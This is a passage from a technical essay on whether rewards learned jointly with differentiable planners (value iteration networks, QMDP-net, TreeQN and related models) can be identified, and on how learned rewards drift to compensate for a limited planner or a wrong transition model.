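Differentiable planners contain similar pairs. The negated pair corresponds to the VIN's sign flip. The stay-put planner is nearly the greedy one, because its model never moves the agent, so only immediate rewards distinguish the actions. But designers write the planning algorithm, which excludes some degenerate pairs. For example, if every reward is 0, value iteration gives every action a value of 0, so the agent cannot act with purpose. The impossibility argument applies in full only when training can shape the whole planner. When the transition model is learned, training can shape part of the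 planner.

### Learning a planner and a reward together

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested learning the planner and the rewards jointly. They wanted to infer people's goals without knowing their biases in advance. They modelled the demonstrator's planner with a VIN, which took a gridworld's walls and a reward map as input. The map held a separate adjustable reward for every cell of each gridworld, whereas the original VIN uses a network to produce its reward map.

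The gridworlds were 14 × 14, with a positive or negative reward in seven cells, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The twelve demonstrators were simulated. One planned optimally, two discounted the future inconsistently, one was short-sighted, two misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The VIN learned from 8,000 demonstrated policies, each in its own gridworld.

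Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, but this is not enough to find the rewards. If the demonstrator is optimal, a planner that maximises the true reward $r$ predicts the same actions as one that minimises $-r$. Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions that can separate these planners.

- *The demonstrator is close to optimal.* They first trained the VIN to imitate an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated policies with random rewards. They then used it to infer the demonstrator's rewards, and finally trained the planner and rewards jointly from that starting point.
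- *Some of the demonstrator's rewards are known.* They trained the VIN on 7,000 policies with known rewards, froze it, and inferred the rewards for the remaining 1,000.

The score for the inferred rewards was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner collected when using them. A second measure was how often each planner, using its inferred rewards, predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. The figures below are for the optimal demonstrator.

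| Method | True reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, rewards inferred | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| VIN trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| VIN started as an optimal planner, then joint training | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Joint training from scratch predicted moves most accurately but recovered almost nothing of the reward. Many cells have several equally good moves, so none of the accuracies could be very high. But joint training from scratch also predicted each of the other demonstrators' moves most accurately, and the test used new walls. So a planner and a reward can generalise together to new layouts even when the reward is useless to any other planner.

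The table lists the same score, 2.6%, for all twelve demonstrators, which would be surprising if the twelve sets of learned rewards differed much. However, a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in alternation, also from scratch, scored between −8.7% and −0.8%, so the failure itself seems real.

The confusion of $r$ with $-r$ probably doesn't fully explain the scores. If some runs had found the true reward and others its negative, some scores would have been very high and others very low, but the reported spread across the ten runs is only a few percentage points. It seems more likely that training produced an encoding of the rewards that the planner can use but that differs from the true reward. A flipped sign is the simplest example of such an encoding.

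Both assumptions worked. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the VIN trained on known rewards scored 89.5%, and the one that started as an optimal planner scored 86.4%. Assuming an optimal demonstrator without training the planner further gave 67.0%. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the gain from learning the planner was smaller than the loss from using a VIN instead of an exact planner. The exact planner's score of 98.1% on the optimal demonstrator supports this. But that planner also assumes an optimal demonstrator, and it scored below 9% on two of the noisy ones and 71.9% on average over all twelve. A hand-written planner therefore helps to recover the reward only if it plans in nearly the same way as the demonstrator.

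### What the differentiable MPC experiments measured

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* is a useful comparison because the true parameters of its controllers were known. Its plots for the experiment with linear dynamics show that the four runs that learned the wrong dynamics also had an imperfect imitation loss. These failures were therefore not cases of non-identifiability, in which wrong parameters fit the training data as well as the right ones. The learner already knew the cost, which probably ruled out most wrong parameters that would have fit equally well.

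The evidence about learned costs is weaker. For the pendulum and cartpole, the paper plots only the imitation loss, not the error in the cost's parameters, so we cannot confirm from the plots that the learner often recovered the true cost. This matters most in the runs that learned the cost and the dynamics together, where an error in one could compensate for an error in the other.

Even with this simple cost, different weights can produce the same behaviour. The cost squares the weighted distance to the goal, so doubling all the weights makes every cost four times larger and leaves the best controls unchanged. Reversing the sign of any weight has no effect. The learner could therefore have recovered at most the goal and the relative sizes of the weights. Learning the weights and the goal at the same time was also unstable, so the experimenters had to alternate between them every ten epochs.

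### Conditions that identify the reward

Suppose designers supply the correct transitions. If the loss also fixes every Q-value, then $r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V^*(s')$ determines the reward uniquely. If the loss covers only actions, it determines neither the value function nor the corresponding shaping of the reward.

Engineers often know the transitions. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) treats the vehicle's dynamics as known and uses differentiable MPC as the last stage of a larger network, which computes the costs and targets from its hidden state. The paper uses a version without added constraints to show that such a controller can express as wide a range of policies as an ordinary network. If so, knowing the dynamics probably does little to fix the meaning of the costs, because the network could compute an action before the MPC stage and then set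 the target to produce it.

Designers can also fix the reward and learn only the transitions. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) does this with a reward map that has a positive value at the goal and a small penalty everywhere else. The stated aim is to avoid defects in network-generated maps, especially large maps. With the reward fixed, training cannot adjust it to compensate for a wrong transition, so errors remain in the transition model or show up in behaviour.

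Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or transitions can identify that reward up to an added constant, provided that the transitions are known and the two settings differ enough. A second discount factor helps because shaping cancels out only under the discount factor that defines it. In B, "right" beats "stay" by 0.1 under both the true reward and the version shaped with $V^*$. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, the gap becomes 0.5 under the true reward but remains 0.1 under the shaped one, so the two rewards now lead to different action probabilities.

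Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a program can run. For two discount factors in one environment, the test subtracts each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank $|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. In the A–B–G task, the matrix for "right" minus the matrix for "stay" has rank 2, so the task passes.

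The leftover constant leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent keeps receiving it forever, including in G. If the episode ends in G, adding 1 to every reward would make staying in B worth 10 and reaching G worth 2.

Restricting the possible rewards also helps. Rolland and colleagues give a similar rank test for rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, and the test is easier to pass with fewer features. If the reward depends only on the state, one expert can be enough.

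These tests are fragile when the transitions are estimated from data, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. Cao and colleagues similarly note that the equations behind their theorem must be well conditioned, or small errors in the observed policy can become large errors in the reward. Joint training makes the problem worse because the transition model is also unknown.

### Does sharing one reward network explain the sensible maps?

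The published VIN maps look like something a person would write, which is odd if training on actions leaves so much undetermined. This is probably because one small reward module has to work for thousands of grids.

The VIN's 5 × 5 patches prevent the module from outputting $V^*$ for every grid. If it could, the network could set its value filters to zero and let each reward filter read the neighbouring cell in one direction. Each Q-value would then equal the value of the cell that the move leads to, and the agent could reach the goal without any planning by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. The patches also rule out the rewards that match the stay-put model. The network cannot invent a separate false transition for each cell either, because all cells share the same filters.

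Shah and colleagues shared the planner across gridworlds but gave every cell of every map its own free reward parameter, and joint training from scratch did not recover the reward. This fits the explanation, but the comparison with the original VIN is loose because the VIN received the goal's position as an input, whereas Shah and colleagues' network had to infer where the rewards were. A cleaner experiment would train the same planner on the same grids, using in turn a local reward module, a shared module that reads the whole grid, and free rewards for each cell.

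I expect the module that reads the whole grid to be the informative case, because sharing alone doesn't prevent a large network from computing values or distances. Reward heads are usually closer to this case than to a 5 × 5 filter, since a latent state can summarise the whole observation.

Even with behaviour from many maps, one ambiguity remains that no amount of data removes. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. Their examples include the weather and stock prices. The layout of a maze also fits, since it stays the same throughout an episode whatever the agent does. In a task without a terminal state, adding 5 to every reward on one maze but not on another would not change the agent's choices on either. Behaviour therefore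 does not show how the sizes of rewards compare across maps, although a module that reads only small patches may have little ability to add a different constant on each map.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Some of these ambiguities are harmless for some uses of the reward. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating both the training data and the result of using the reward as functions of the reward. The data are good enough for a use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use.

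By this standard, the actions of an optimal or noisily optimal agent are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Someone who only wants to run the trained agent on its original task can ignore reward shaping and scaling, but they matter to anyone who wants to read the rewards, because two different reward functions then count as different results.

Moving the reward to another planner is riskier, because even correcting the transition model can break an agent that worked. The rewards that match the model in which every action ends the episode equal $Q^*$, and with that model the agent goes straight to G. With the same rewards and the true transitions, the agent walks to B and stays there forever, because each step in B gives a reward of 0.9, which adds up to 9, while moving to G gives only 1.

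Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, a reward function can fit all the Q-values from the old environment and still have any expected reward wherever the new environment's transitions differ. In the A–B–G task, for example, moving right from A never leads directly to G, so a reward of 50 for that transition would affect no Q-value. If the agent later works in an environment where the move sometimes does lead to G, the 50 would affect Q-values. This particular ambiguity disappears for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

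The test by Skalse and colleagues gives a yes or no, and it can be hard to apply. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much the ambiguity could cost. They collect all the reward functions that fit the data, define a loss for the intended use, and choose the decision whose worst loss over that set is smallest:

$$\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

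Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, $x$ is the decision, such as a policy to deploy, and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss if $r$ is the true reward. If the result is small, the ambiguity hardly matters for that use. Lazzati and Metelli criticise most existing methods for picking an arbitrary member of $\mathcal{R}$ and treating it as the truth. Joint training does much the same, and which member it picks depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. Joint training also has a larger set of candidates, because Lazzati and Metelli take the transitions as known when they decide which rewards fit.

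## Rewards that make up for a weak planner or a wrong model

If the planner is exact and its transition model is correct, the task's true reward already gives the best behaviour, so learning a different reward cannot improve it. A limited planner can do better with a different reward. Suppose the planner in the A–B–G task compares only immediate rewards. Under the true reward, both actions in A score 0, so the agent has to pick at random. If the reward module outputs the optimal Q-values instead, the agent goes straight to G, so a loss on actions would favour this false reward.

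### Internal rewards for limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that designers should often give an agent a different reward from the one they use to judge it. They call the designers' reward the objective reward and the agent's the internal reward. They claim that when an agent is limited in how far it plans, what it observes or what its model can represent, it can earn more objective reward by planning with the right internal reward than with the objective reward itself.

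In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. One worm is at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The objective reward is 1 per worm. The bird's planner looks a fixed number of moves ahead, so with this reward alone, every action scores 0 when the worm is further away than that, and the bird wanders at random. The internal reward added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current state, which made it search systematically. At intermediate planning depths this helped a good deal, in some cases as much as two more moves of lookahead. At a depth of eight moves, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the objective reward was already optimal, so the internal reward gave no advantage.

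Another experiment tested a wrong model. The grid had a dark room of two cells in the middle, and the bird's location sensor could not tell the two cells apart. The bird planned as far ahead as necessary, but its model represented the room as one place from which the bird would sometimes come out on the far side. With the objective reward, the bird kept entering the room and coming out where it went in, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues then searched for the best reward weights and found 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for the recent error of the bird's model, and 0.047 for trying rarely used actions. With this reward, the bird walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room.

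The largest weight in the best reward was therefore a penalty for going where the model was unreliable, which had nothing to do with worms. The same weights worked in a second grid, where a fan blew the bird backwards in a way its model could not represent. With them, the bird earned 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 under the objective reward. An internal reward can therefore be quite general and still reflect the agent's weaknesses more than its task.

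Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward. If they are right, improving the planner and model should reduce the benefit of letting the reward module drift, though many false rewards would still fit the behaviour equally well.

### Finding the reward by gradient

That search worked by simulating agents with many different weights. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced it with a gradient method that adjusts the reward while the agent is acting. They treat the numbers in the reward function as parameters of the policy, since the planner turns them into behaviour. The method estimates how the objective return changes with the action probabilities, as ordinary policy-gradient methods do, and then how those probabilities change with the reward. The second step requires a gradient through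 the planner, like the one that trains a value iteration network. They compute this gradient with a recursion that has the same form as planning, so a program can do both in one pass.

They also prove that a suitable reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model. The proof uses the formula that gave every false transition model a matching reward in the A–B–G task, but replaces $Q^*$ with any scores that would make the agent behave well. Because a reward can be chosen to suit any model, it is impossible to infer the reward from behaviour, and training can use the reward to correct the agent's behaviour.

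Sorg and colleagues tested this by giving the bird a fixed model of the corridors that left out the walls between them. The reward was a table with one adjustable number for each observation and action. Agents at every planning depth eventually reached the optimal return, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Deeper planning slowed it further, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. With a bad model, much of the reward training goes toward compensating for the planner's mistakes.

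The reward can also do the job of a value function. Planners with a short horizon often use a leaf-evaluation heuristic, an estimate of future value added at the point where lookahead stops. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) shows that in many agents, a reward function can reproduce the effect of any such heuristic, but some reward functions have effects that no heuristic can reproduce. One way to reproduce a heuristic is potential shaping, which doesn't change the choices of a full planner. If lookahead stops after $d$ moves, the shaping terms no longer cancel completely and leave $\gamma^d \Phi$ of the last state, which is a leaf value.

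### Reward bonuses for Atari

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) applied the gradient method to a convolutional network and 25 Atari games. The planner was UCT, a tree search that simulates many sequences of actions from the current state, gives more simulations to actions that have done well or had few trials, and picks the action with the highest average return. It used the game emulator as its model, so its predictions were right, but it was weak because it tried only 100 sequences, each 100 frames long.

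The network received the last four screens and produced a bonus for each action, which the planner, UCT, added to the change in score. Training adjusted only this bonus, using the score from actual play. UCT did significantly better with the bonus than without it on 18 of the 25 games. In Q\*Bert, its mean score rose from 2,706 to 47,599.

Computing the bonus takes time that could go to more search, so Guo and colleagues also tested search without the bonus, doubling either the length or the number of simulated sequences. Both versions took slightly longer per decision than search with the bonus, but the bonus still beat the better of the two on 15 of the 18 games. In Q\*Bert, the longer search reached only 6,444. The bonus did not always help, however. In Up'n Down, the mean score fell from 127,515 to 103,351 when it was added.

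In one example from Ms. Pacman, the network gave a negative bonus for continuing towards an enemy and positive bonuses for moving away, although none of these moves changed the score. In an example from Q\*Bert, where the player can fall off a pyramid, the network penalised a step over the edge. The fall takes many frames without changing the score, so a search that stops early may find no difference between falling and standing safely. In both examples the bonus includes a forecast of later consequences, which one would normally call a value.

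Guo and colleagues kept the score as a separate term, so an engineer can still see which part of the total reward comes from the task. A reward module that learns the whole total does not separate out that part.

### QMDP-net

In these experiments, the designers wanted a reward that differed from the task's. QMDP-net (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) is closer to the value iteration network in that it learns a reward and transitions by imitation, but it is built for tasks where the agent's location is uncertain.

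In the navigation tasks, a robot has a map, a goal and a belief, which is a probability for each position it might be in. Its sensors detect only obstacles in the neighbouring cells. The first part of the network updates the belief after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s), \qquad b_{\text{new}}(s') = \eta\, Z(s',o)\, b'(s')$$

The learned transition model $T$ moves the probabilities to where the action should have taken the robot. The learned observation model $Z$ then reduces the probability of positions where the observation would be unlikely, and $\eta$ rescales the result to sum to 1.

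The second part is the planner, which uses an approximate algorithm called QMDP. It runs $K$ sweeps of value iteration as though the robot always knew its position, and then averages the Q-values over the belief:

$$q(a) = \sum_s Q_K(s,a)\, b(s)$$

A final layer turns these averages into action probabilities. QMDP is fast, but it plans as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next move, so it gives moves no credit for helping the robot find out where it is.

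The reward module is a small convolutional network that takes the map, goal and initial belief and outputs a reward for every cell and action. The planner's learned transition filters are separate from those in the belief update. As in the VIN, the planner's filters are the same at every cell, so the reward map has to account for obstacles.

The loss compares the network's actions with those of an expert. During training, the network never receives the robot's true position or the task's rewards. Karkus and colleagues used QMDP itself, with the true model, as the expert and kept only the runs that reached the goal. The navigation training sets had five such runs in each of 10,000 random environments. The table gives success rates in new environments, and the last column is for a convolutional network with memory but no planner.

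| Task | QMDP with true model | QMDP-net | Network without planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 × 18 grid, noisy | 98.1% | 98.8% | 41.4% |
| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.2% |
| 19 × 19 maze, noisy | 63.1% | 93.9% | 19.2% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| Grasping objects by touch | 98.3% | 99.6% | 92.8% |

QMDP-net clearly beat QMDP, the planner it contains, in both mazes and on Hallway2, a small navigation problem that researchers designed to expose QMDP's weakness. It could do better because it was trained only on QMDP's successful runs. When Karkus and colleagues included unsuccessful runs, the advantage disappeared. Selecting runs that reached the goal gave the network information about the task that QMDP's actions alone would not have provided.

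The Hallway2 result is weaker evidence about learned rewards than the gap implies, because the network without a planner also beat QMDP by a wide margin there. The mazes are better evidence because networks without a planner failed on them almost completely. QMDP-net's success there apparently depended on its planner, and on the planner using something other than the true model.

### "Incorrect", but useful

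Karkus and colleagues say that QMDP-net learns "incorrect", but useful models, meaning that training can find a false model that compensates for QMDP's approximations. To demonstrate this without any learning, they changed the rewards by hand in the 29 × 29 maze, ran ordinary QMDP with the changed rewards, and scored the result with the original ones.

| Rewards given to QMDP | Success | Original reward earned |
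|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 63.2% | 1.09 |
| Staying put costs 20 times as much | 65.0% | 1.71 |
| Staying put costs 50 times as much, turning right 10 times | 93.0% | 4.96 |

With the true rewards, the robot often stops and never moves again. Suppose it is equally likely to be in any of three positions, where the best moves are turning left, turning right and going forward, respectively. The best move is worth 10, and each wasted step lowers that value by 0.5. Turning left is worth 10 in the first position and 9 in the other two, where the robot wastes one step turning and another turning back. That averages 9.33, and turning right averages the same. Going forward could hit a wall. Staying put is worth 9.5 in every position, so the robot stays, gets no new information about its position, and makes the same choice at the next step.

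A larger penalty for staying makes the robot turn. This hardly helped on its own, perhaps because the robot then turned left and straight back again. Penalising right turns as well breaks the symmetry between the two directions. Nothing in the task makes right turns worse than left turns, so a person who read these rewards without knowing about QMDP's weakness would misunderstand what the robot was meant to do.

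The experiment shows that changing the reward alone can produce most of the improvement seen in QMDP-net. QMDP-net may still have improved in other ways, since training could also change the observation model, the final layer and both sets of transitions.

### What the learned model looks like

The appendix to *QMDP-Net* shows a learned reward and learned transitions. The rewards are negative at obstacles and positive at the goal. Karkus and colleagues call this reasonable, but note that the values do not directly match the task's rewards (−0.1 per step, −10 for hitting an obstacle and +20 for reaching the goal).

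The transitions are harder to interpret. The belief update and the planner learned different probabilities for the same movements, and forcing them to share one set sometimes led to worse policies. The planner's action channels also aren't matched to the robot's actions, so the first channel need not represent the robot's first action. The network learns a separate reward map for each channel, so to find the reward for moving left, someone would first have to work out from the transition filters which channel, if any, represents that move.

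These pictures come from the noisy 18 × 18 grid, where QMDP with the true model already succeeded 98.1% of the time, so a false reward could not have raised the success rate much. Karkus and colleagues show no learned rewards for the mazes, where one would expect the largest distortions.

### When more planning makes the agent worse

Karkus and colleagues also trained QMDP-net on 30 × 30 grids with 90 sweeps of value iteration, then ran it with different numbers of sweeps on maps of real buildings up to 151 cells long.

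| Map | QMDP with true model | 90 sweeps | 180 sweeps | 450 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Research Lab | 90.2% | 40.8% | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| Freiburg, building 079 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Belgioioso Castle | 95.8% | 60.0% | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| MIT, part of one building | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.0% | 91.4% |

Increasing the number of sweeps from 90 to 180 helped on every map, because information about the goal could travel further. Increasing it to 450 helped on two maps, but lowered success from 96.0% to 91.4% on the MIT map and slightly on the Freiburg map. Karkus and colleagues explain that the learned model need not match the true one and can overfit to the number of sweeps used in training.

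The declines are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Even with true rewards, more accurate values would not necessarily improve QMDP's performance, because it still ignores the robot's future uncertainty. But the paper's explanation is plausible, because the A–B–G agent fails in a similar way when its rewards are the optimal Q-values. It reaches G if it compares only immediate rewards, but it stays in B forever if it plans two moves ahead with the true transitions. With the true reward, the same two-move planner would go straight to G.

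If training has fitted a reward to one planner, extra planning can make the agent fail, just as correcting the transition model can. Whether it does depends on which false reward training found. If the module had learned the reward shaped with $V^*$, the agent would have reached G at any planning depth. A loss on the shallow planner's choice of action cannot distinguish between these two rewards, so designers would have to change the depth to find out which one the module learned.

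### Training the whole model for control

In *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021) explicitly aim for this compensation. Most model-based agents train their transition and reward models to predict what happens next, but Nikishin and colleagues train both so that the Q-values computed from them work well in the real environment. They get the gradient by differentiating the model's Bellman equation at its solution, as Zhao and colleagues did for larger mazes.

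Their argument for this starts from a bound. Let $\hat Q$ be the Q-values that solve the learned model's Bellman equation. Then

$$\max_{s,a} \big|Q^*(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\big| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute difference, over all states and actions, between one Bellman update of $\hat Q$ with the true model and one with the learned model. For a single state and action, that difference is the error in the learned reward plus the error that the learned transitions cause in the discounted value of the next state.

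Training for accurate prediction reduces the reward error and the transition error separately, while training for control reduces their sum. The sum can be zero even when neither error is, because an error in the reward can cancel one in the transitions. Letting errors cancel is useful when the model is too simple to predict everything.

Nikishin and colleagues tested this on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for a maximum return of 500. They shrank the hidden layers of the transition and reward networks to as little as one unit each. Even at this size, a model trained for control could produce an agent with a return of 500, while equally small models trained for prediction produced significantly worse agents. The successful model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. At the two small sizes where the paper compares prediction errors,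 the models trained for control predicted the next state less accurately than a network with random weights.

So good performance is very weak evidence that a jointly trained transition model is accurate. The paper reports no errors for the reward network, so we can't tell whether the rewards drifted as far as the predicted states, though the loss would have allowed it. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that the true model is "not identifiable" under their method, but regard this as an advantage because training can settle on whichever equivalent model is easiest to represent.

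### Is the drift a benefit?

Designers who care only about performance have good reason to agree with Nikishin and colleagues. Every planner that has to act in real time is limited in some way, and the maze robot would have got stuck in more than a third of its runs if the reward had been held to its true values. Extra computation is not always a good substitute for adjusting the reward, as the comparison with longer and wider searches in Atari showed. Karkus and colleagues say openly that they want their network to learn a good policy rather than a correct model.

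The module's outputs no longer have a single meaning. A large penalty for standing still might reflect the task, a planner that tends to get stuck, or an error in the transition model, and the output looks the same in all three cases. Interpreting it requires knowing the planner's weaknesses, which the designers were often relying on training to reveal.

Edits to the module's reward also become unreliable. Suppose that the maze robot's normal penalty for standing still is $c$ per step, but its module contains the hand-made penalty of $50c$. Its owners want it to wait at a charging point, so they add a reward of $10c$ for each step there. That is the right amount under the task's real reward, where waiting would give a net reward of $9c$ per step. In the module, waiting still has a net penalty of $40c$, so the robot drives away. Removing the hand-made penalty first would let the new reward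 work at the charging point, but the robot would again get stuck in the corridors.

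## Tree-structured value networks and the weight given to a reward loss

The effect of reward grounding depends on how much weight the loss on observed rewards gets relative to the loss on the planner's output. Of three networks published in 2017, the Predictron has no reward loss, the Value Prediction Network trains its reward module on observed outcomes alone, and TreeQN mixes the two losses.

### Internal rewards without a target

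The Predictron, which Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2017), in *The Predictron*, introduced, predicts values and does not choose actions. It encodes an observation as a latent state and then applies a learned model several times. Step $k$ of the model outputs a new latent state, an internal reward $r^k$ and an internal discount $\gamma^k$, and a value head estimates the remaining return $v^k$. The prediction after $k$ steps is

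$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\big(r^2 + \gamma^2(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}(r^k + \gamma^k v^k)\dots)\big)$$

Training compares this sum with the return that followed in the real environment, but the individual rewards have no target. Silver and colleagues state that these rewards need not match real ones, because one internal step can represent many real steps and can carry a larger reward than any real event.

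Training the prediction at every depth $k$ does not determine the internal rewards either. Suppose the value head gives the correct value for the current state and the model leaves the latent state unchanged, with every internal reward at 0 and every discount at 1. Then $g^k$ is correct at every depth, although the rewards contain no information.

The trained networks did use their internal rewards. When the experimenters fixed the rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1, predictions became much worse, both on random mazes and in a simulated game of pool. Internal rewards can therefore make a network more accurate even when nobody can say what any one of them refers to. In one maze task, the Predictron had to predict the path that a fixed policy would follow. It built up its answer in order from the starting cell, often adding several moves per internal step. In the pool game, the experimenters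 used the predictions to choose among 256 shots and pocketed 27 balls in 50 episodes, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network.

### Rewards learned only from observation

Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, describe their network (VPN) as a grounded Predictron, because each internal step corresponds to an action in the environment. The loss at time $t$ is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} \big(R_t - v_t^l\big)^2 + \big(r_t - r_t^l\big)^2$$

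plus a similar term for the discount. Here $r_t$ is the observed reward, $R_t$ is the target for the value, and $v_t^l$ and $r_t^l$ are the network's predictions after $l$ internal steps. MuZero later trained its reward head on observed rewards in much the same way.

The VPN searches a tree of latent states to choose its actions and to compute the targets $R_t$, but no gradient passes through the tree. The value loss changes the encoder and the transition model, which supply the reward module's input, but not the reward module's weights. Those weights therefore cannot learn an error that compensates for a weakness in the planner.

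An agent can plan well with such a module. In a maze where each goal gives a reward of 2 and each step a penalty of 0.2, the VPN with five steps of lookahead scored 9.29 on average, against 8.66 for a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values without a search. Exhaustive search for the best route scored 9.71. In mazes with more walls than those in training, the VPN scored 8.31 and the DQN 7.08.

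A reward loss can only use rewards that the agent has observed, and a trained agent mostly observes the results of its own preferred actions. Oh and colleagues therefore used a further million transitions from a random policy to train the module that predicts rewards and discounts, though only in the maze task and not in their Atari experiments. They report that this reduced the bias towards the agent's own behaviour and slightly improved performance.

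### How TreeQN computes a Q-value

TreeQN, by Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, puts the tree inside the network, so that the loss on Q-values trains everything in it. For Atari, an encoder turns the last four screens into a latent state $z$ of 512 numbers. The transition model then predicts a next latent state for each action $a$ in two steps:

$$z^{\text{env}} = z + \tanh(W^{\text{env}} z + b^{\text{env}}), \qquad z^{a} = z^{\text{env}} + \tanh(W^{a} z^{\text{env}})$$

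All actions share the first step, which can represent changes that happen whatever the agent does. The second step has a separate matrix for each action. Before each transition, the network rescales the latent state to length 1, which stops it from growing or shrinking as the tree gets deeper.

The reward head is a small two-layer network that reads a latent state and outputs one reward per action. The value head is a linear function of the latent state. TreeQN expands every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth $d$ and combines the results from the bottom up:

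$$Q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \gamma\, V^{(\lambda)}(z^{a})$$

$$V^{(\lambda)}(z) = \begin{cases} V(z) & \text{at depth } d \\ (1-\lambda)\,V(z) + \lambda\, b\big(Q(z,\cdot)\big) & \text{above it} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how far the network relies on the deeper estimates rather than on the value head. The backup function $b$ replaces the usual maximum with an average that favours the better actions:

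$$b(x) = \sum_i x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

This average passes some of the gradient to every branch of the tree, whereas a maximum would pass it only to the best path. But the average is lower than the maximum, so exact rewards no longer give exact Q-values. In the A–B–G task, the two actions in B have values 1 and 0.9, and $b$ gives 0.95 instead of 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and every other component exact, a tree of depth two then values moving right from A at 0.86 instead of the correct 0.9. The loss on Q-values falls if the reward head assigns that move a small positive reward, although the task gives no reward for it.

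ATreeC is a variant that converts the tree's Q-values into action probabilities and trains them as a policy.

### Two extra losses

Farquhar and colleagues expected that some training on observed data might help to connect the tree to the environment, and might also make its plans easier to interpret. They tested two additions to the Q-learning loss. Reward grounding adds

$$\eta_r \sum_{l=1}^{d} \big(\hat r_{l} - r_{t+l-1}\big)^2$$

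where $\hat r_l$ is the reward that the tree predicts for the $l$-th of the actions the agent really took from time $t$, and $r_{t+l-1}$ is the reward it received. State grounding adds a similar penalty with weight $\eta_s$. It compares the latent state that the tree predicts after those actions with the encoding of the state that the agent reached.

They tried a range of weights for each loss on Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. An intermediate reward-loss weight $\eta_r$ raised the final score, while the state-grounding loss did not help at any weight. All their later experiments used $\eta_r = 1$ and $\eta_s = 0$.

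Their explanation is that observed rewards are already part of what the Q-values have to predict, so learning them directly helps reduce the main loss. Predicting latent states might improve the representation, but it does not teach the network any part of that target. The explanation is reasonable, but it is based on only one game. They also chose the weight by the score it produced. The paper does not report how closely the reward head matched the observed rewards at a weight of 1 or any other weight.

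### What a weighted reward loss does

A calculation for a single transition gives some idea of what to expect. Let $r$ be the true reward, $r'$ the reward head's output, and $c$ whatever the planner adds for later steps. The correct Q-value is $q$. If the rest of the planner is off by $e$, so that $q = r + c + e$, training minimises

$$(r' + c - q)^2 + \eta\,(r' - r)^2$$

Write $\delta$ for the reward error $r' - r$. The loss becomes $(\delta - e)^2 + \eta\,\delta^2$, and its derivative $2(\delta - e) + 2\eta\,\delta$ is zero when $\delta = e/(1+\eta)$. Hence

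$$r' = r + \frac{e}{1+\eta}$$

For $e = 0.4$ this gives:

| Weight $\eta$ | Error in the reward | Remaining error in the Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 99 | 0.004 | 0.396 |

The two errors always add up to $e$. A weight of 1, as in TreeQN, splits the planner's error evenly between the reward and the Q-value. No finite weight removes the reward error completely, and reducing that error makes the Q-value less accurate. This could be one reason an intermediate weight worked best on Seaquest. Another could be that a heavily weighted reward loss dominates the training of the encoder, which all the components share.

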